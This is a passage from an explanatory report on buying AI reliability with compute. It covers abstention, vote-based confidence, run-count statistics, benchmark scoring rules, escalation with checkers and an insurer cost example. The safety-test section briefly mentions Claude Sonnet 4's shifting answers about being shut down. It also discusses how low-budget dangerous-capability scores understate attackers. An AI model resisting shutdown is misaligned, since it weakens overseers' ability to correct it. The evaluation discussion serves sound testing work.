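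A model should sometimes decline to answer. If a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, nobody can answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with missing details, false premises or no known answer. It compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models declined these questions 24% less often on average.

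That comparison reflects training as well as compute, so another test varied the budget of a single reasoning model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the budget grew, the model answered more of the answerable questions correctly. It declined unanswerable questions less often on one set of mathematics problems and no more often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

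The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models recognise internally that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only correct answers teaches models to commit to an answer. A system prompt describing when to decline made both kinds of model decline more often.

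A test of coding agents had a similar result. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini received reports of bugs that did not exist. It correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than raising the effort level.

### Agreement among samples

A system can also estimate confidence without asking the model, by drawing several samples and counting how many agree. For example, it might answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples match. Suppose it gets 100 questions of three kinds, and each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer.

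| Kind of question | Number | Chance that one sample is right | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usually right | 60 | 95% | 59.3 | 59.3 | 0 |
| Model undecided | 25 | 50% | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Steady mistake | 15 | 5% | 14.8 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Total | 100 | 70% | 76.9 | 60.7 | 16.2 |

The system answers 77% of the questions and is right on 79% of those, compared with 70% for single samples. The rule removes most errors on the undecided questions, but it misses nearly all the mistakes that the model repeats as consistently as right answers. Drawing 100 samples and requiring 80 to match would raise accuracy on the answered questions only to 80%.

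More reasoning could make this signal better or worse. If it made the model usually right on all 25 undecided questions, accuracy on the questions it answered would rise to 85%. If it made the model usually right on 15 of them and steadily wrong on the other ten, single-sample accuracy would still rise slightly, to 72.5%, but about 25 errors would pass the rule, up from 16. The competition-mathematics results described earlier were mixed. At higher effort, the remaining errors became steadier for Inkling and more scattered for Kimi K3.

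Real models often give the same wrong answer repeatedly when asked a hard question many times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step prompting, the agreed answer was wrong in 28% of such cases.

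Ding also drew ten samples from newer Claude models on each of 48 GPQA questions. At least eight of Claude Opus 4.7's samples agreed on 42 of the questions (88%), and 15 of those agreed answers (36%) were wrong. Withholding answers that fell short of this agreement would have removed only six, five of them wrong, and raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the agreed answers were wrong. The sample is small, and a few GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make some right answers look like consistent mistakes.

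Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content across orders on only 56% of questions. Agreement across reordered versions of a question is therefore a stricter test than agreement across exact repeats.

A second model is not a fully independent check either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the shared questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would have produced about five matches, given how often each model picked each option.

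## How can someone test and buy reliability for a task?

The most useful test is to run a sample of real tasks several times at each compute setting. This shows which tasks fail every time and which fail only sometimes. Extra compute can often fix the occasional failures, but consistent ones usually need a better source of information, a clearer request or a human reviewer.

### Setting up the test

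The tester should choose tasks that resemble the real work and decide what counts as success before running any of them. They should record the exact model version, prompt, tools, effort setting, output limit, number of attempts and rule for choosing an answer, because changing any of these can change the result. Alternating between the settings being compared keeps a busy server or an altered website from affecting only one of them.

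The tester then compares the settings task by task. If the AI succeeds at a task in two of five runs at low effort and four of five at high effort, the difference for that task is +0.4. The average of these differences estimates the gain from high effort, and their spread gives the margin of error. Comparing each task with itself removes most of the noise from differences in task difficulty.

Repeated runs of one task count as one observation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with five tasks run three times each, which makes five paired observations, not 15. The average difference was positive, but its t statistic was 2.41, below the 2.776 needed for significance with five pairs. The book also warns against picking the best run after seeing the results.

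The results should include accuracy, pass^k, rerun agreement and cost. Rerun agreement on a task is the share of pairs of runs that have the same outcome. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten pairs agree. For cost, the median, the 95th percentile and the share of runs that hit the output limit are more informative than the mean alone. In competition mathematics tests by Hariri and colleagues, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's high-effort answers reached a limit of 81,920 tokens, while none of its low-effort answers did.

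### How many runs one task needs

If a model fails a task at rate f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n straight successes.

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
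| 300 | 1.0% (just under) |

For larger numbers of runs, the limit is close to 3/n. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and getting it below 1% would then take more than 470 runs in total, with no second failure.

These limits assume that the runs are independent and that nothing changes afterwards. If all 300 runs happen on one afternoon and use the same search results, they are weak evidence of reliability next week. A new model version also requires a new test. At $4 a run, 300 runs of an agent cost $1,200 for one task, so few users can afford this guarantee for many tasks.

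Running 300 different tasks once each gives an estimate of the average failure rate across tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of the real work and all succeed, that rate is probably below 1%, but a few kinds of request could still fail every time.

### Why an average needs fewer runs per task

In an average over many tasks, lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out. Suppose a test has N tasks with R runs each, V is the variance of the success rate between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the average score, as an estimate for similar new tasks, is

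(V + w/R) / N.

More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. With V at 0.15 and w at 0.05, a test of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.5 points with one run per task and 4.0 points with five. Unlimited runs per task would reduce it only to 3.9, while 200 tasks with one run each would reduce it to 3.2.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied this formula to the programming experiment with 16 models described at the start of this report. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. They recommend running each task two or three times in a pilot, which is enough to estimate V and w, and then spending the rest of the budget on more tasks. The models ran at a low temperature and, on most problems, either passed all five runs or failed all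 five, so repetition could help more in experiments where results vary more between runs.

If new tasks are expensive to write, it makes sense to run each one more times. The most efficient number of runs per task is √(w c_p / (V c_g)), where c_p is the cost of adding a task and c_g the cost of a run. In the paper's data, five runs per task were best when a new task cost about 88 times as much as a run.

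Repeated runs also matter more when comparing two settings on a fixed set of tasks, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out. With w at 0.05 for both settings and 100 tasks, the difference in score has a standard error of 3.2 points with one run per setting and 1.0 with ten. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole test per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. This assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the same agent, the median in the paper's experiments.

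Three runs are often too few to tell which of two options is better. When *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared combinations of coding agent and model, the weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws of three runs each. The study recommends choosing the number of runs based on the smallest difference that would change the decision. A buyer who would switch settings only for a 10-point gain doesn't need to pay for a test that can detect a 1-point gain.

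### How the rules of a test change the score

A published score also depends on the test's compute limit and its method for choosing an answer. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with much larger token limits than usual. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens increased scores on Humanity's Last Exam by an average of 11.9 points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points, but the sample had only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling a limit of 16 million tokens added just 0.3 points.

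The models could also submit more than one answer, and a run counted as solved if any submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when it learned whether each answer was correct. A user may not get even the 9.3-point gain, because they would have to know which submission to keep. On the medical test HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

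Splitting the same number of tokens into ten short runs instead of one long run raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one success from 42% to 61%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share rose only from 67% to 70%, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress.

The selection rule can matter as much as the token limit. Hariri and colleagues collected 80 answers from a Qwen3 reasoning model to each of 120 competition mathematics questions, then scored the same answers in several ways:

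| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of single answers | 75.6% |
| Answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability | 65.8% |
| Most frequent answer | 78.3% |
| At least one of the 80 answers is right | 91.7% |
| All 80 answers are right | 43.3% |

A vendor could truthfully quote 92% for this model and a critic 43%, depending on the rule each uses. A buyer needs the score for the rule the product will use, and a cost figure that includes discarded answers and calls to any checker. Published descriptions often leave this out. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources and found that 69% did not state a token limit and 46% did not state how many submissions each run allowed.

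### Safety tests at a single budget

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on a set of hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per run. A score at one small budget is therefore a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing old and new models at the same budgets, since newer models often gain more from additional compute. Results at small budgets are also useful because they show what someone with little money could do.

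If an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, an attacker who can try 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. Attackers also often have a reliable check, because they can see whether they have broken in. For dangerous abilities, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) at a large k is therefore more informative than average accuracy. For a safeguard that must hold every time, the right measure is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

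Tests of a model's behaviour also need several effort settings, as Claude Sonnet 4's changing answers about being shut down showed.

### Buying with a dependable check

If a test suite or another outside check can show whether an answer is right, the user can start with a low-compute attempt and use more compute only if that attempt fails. Sun and colleagues evaluated a simple version of this rule, in which the model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning setting. If the check rejects the result, the model starts from scratch at the highest.

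This rule matched or improved on the success rate of always using the highest setting once, for all eight models on all four benchmarks. The median saving was 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on graduate-level science and 15.5% on the corrected software repairs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%. Four other models solved more Terminal-Bench tasks but cost more, up to 88% more for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

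As a rough guide, the rule saves money if the low-effort run's chance of success is higher than its cost as a fraction of the high-effort run's cost. If a low-effort run costs a fifth as much, it has to succeed more than 20% of the time. The real threshold is somewhat higher because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to cost the most at high effort.

The comparison with a single attempt favours the rule, because a second attempt helps at any effort level. Sun and colleagues therefore also compared the rule with two attempts at the same setting, using DeepSWE's repeated runs. In every case, the second attempt happens only if the first fails. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

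| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | xhigh, then xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

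For GPT-5.6-sol, making the second attempt at xhigh instead of low costs about $12 per additional task solved. Switching the first attempt to xhigh as well costs about $73 per additional task, so starting at low is a good choice unless a solved task is worth more than that. For GPT-5.6-luna, switching the first attempt to xhigh costs only about 87 cents per additional task, so it makes sense to start there.

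The choice of model can matter more than the escalation rule. Two attempts by GPT-5.6-luna at xhigh effort solve more tasks than two by GPT-5.6-sol at low effort, at a quarter of the price. Asking the model to choose its own effort level from the task description did not consistently beat choosing at random, so it was no substitute for a check.

All these figures assume that the check is always right. GPT-5.6-sol leaves 23% of the DeepSWE tasks unsolved under the low-then-xhigh rule, but with such a check the user knows which ones they are and can give them to a programmer.

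### Buying without a check

Without an outside check, the best use of extra compute depends on how the model fails and how serious a mistake would be. Voting, which means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one, works well when answers are short and easy to compare and the model is usually but not always right. A pilot on tasks with known answers can show whether the most common answer is right more often than a single sampled answer.

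Abstaining is better when leaving a request unanswered does little harm, or when someone else can handle it. The system can decline to answer when its runs disagree, but it will still give a wrong answer when its runs agree on it.

Human review is the better purchase for consistent mistakes and for actions that can't be undone. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the cost of the error. If one answer in 20 is wrong, a reviewer catches 90% of errors and each error costs $40, a review is worth up to $1.80. If the reviewer sees only answers on which the runs disagreed, and half of those are wrong, each review is worth up to $18.

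### A budget from start to finish

Suppose an insurer wants a model to approve or reject small claims. A wrong decision costs $40 to fix, and a human decision costs $3 and is always correct. A model run costs 2 cents at low effort or 10 cents at high effort. These figures and the results below are invented.

The insurer takes 200 past claims with known correct decisions and runs each five times at each setting, for $120 in total. It estimates that at low effort, the model is always right on 80% of claims, right 60% of the time on 15%, and always wrong on 5%. At high effort, it is always right on 85%, right 70% of the time on 10%, and always wrong on the same 5%. Accuracy rises from 89% to 92%, and the chance that two runs disagree falls from 7.2% to 4.2%.

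The insurer can then estimate the cost of each option for 1,000 claims:

| Option | Model cost | Human decisions | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, low effort | $20 | 0 | 110 | $4,420 |
| One run, high effort | $100 | 0 | 80 | $3,300 |
| Vote of five, high effort | $500 | 0 | 66 | $3,150 |
| Three runs, high effort, human decides if any differ | $300 | 63 | 53 | $2,600 |
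| Five runs, low effort, human decides if any differ | $100 | 137 | 52 | $2,570 |
| Human decides every claim | $0 | 1,000 | 0 | $3,000 |

High effort is worth its price compared with a single low-effort run. But it is cheaper to run the model several times and send a human the claims on which the runs disagree. Five low-effort runs work about as well for this as three high-effort ones, because they expose nearly all the claims the model is unsure about.

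About 50 errors remain under every automated option, and they make up most of the cost. This estimate is based on the ten pilot claims that failed in all runs, so the true rate of these errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice between the automated options, since it changes their costs by the same amount. But at 9%, having a human decide every claim would be cheapest.

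The insurer therefore reads the ten claims and finds that eight depended on a policy amendment that the model was not given. If the insurer supplies the amendments and the model then gets those claims right, the remaining errors with the five-run option fall from 52 to about 12 per 1,000, and the total cost falls from $2,570 to about $970. This saves about $1,600, much more than any increase in compute in the table.

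Finally, the insurer tests the whole system, including the human decisions, on 300 new claims. If four results are wrong, the error rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The insurer can accept that limit, test more claims, or keep a human in charge of the larger claims.

### When more compute is the wrong remedy

More reasoning cannot fix some failures, such as the one caused by the missing amendments. To find such cases, a user can add the suspected missing information to a few tasks that always fail and rerun them at the same effort. If they succeed, the user should pay for better access to information and leave the effort setting unchanged.

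An ambiguous request can make a system look unreliable. If a manager asks for "last quarter's sales", some runs may use the calendar year and others the company's financial year, and each may calculate its figure correctly. Voting across runs would make the system choose the same reading every time, even if the manager meant the other one. Asking the manager which year they meant costs less than a second run and resolves the ambiguity.

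More reasoning also won't fix a broken tool, an outdated policy or a test suite that rewards the wrong result. If runs keep stopping at the output limit, the user should raise the limit before raising the reasoning effort. If an agent can send an irreversible payment, requiring approval before that step protects the user even when every run produces the same wrong amount.
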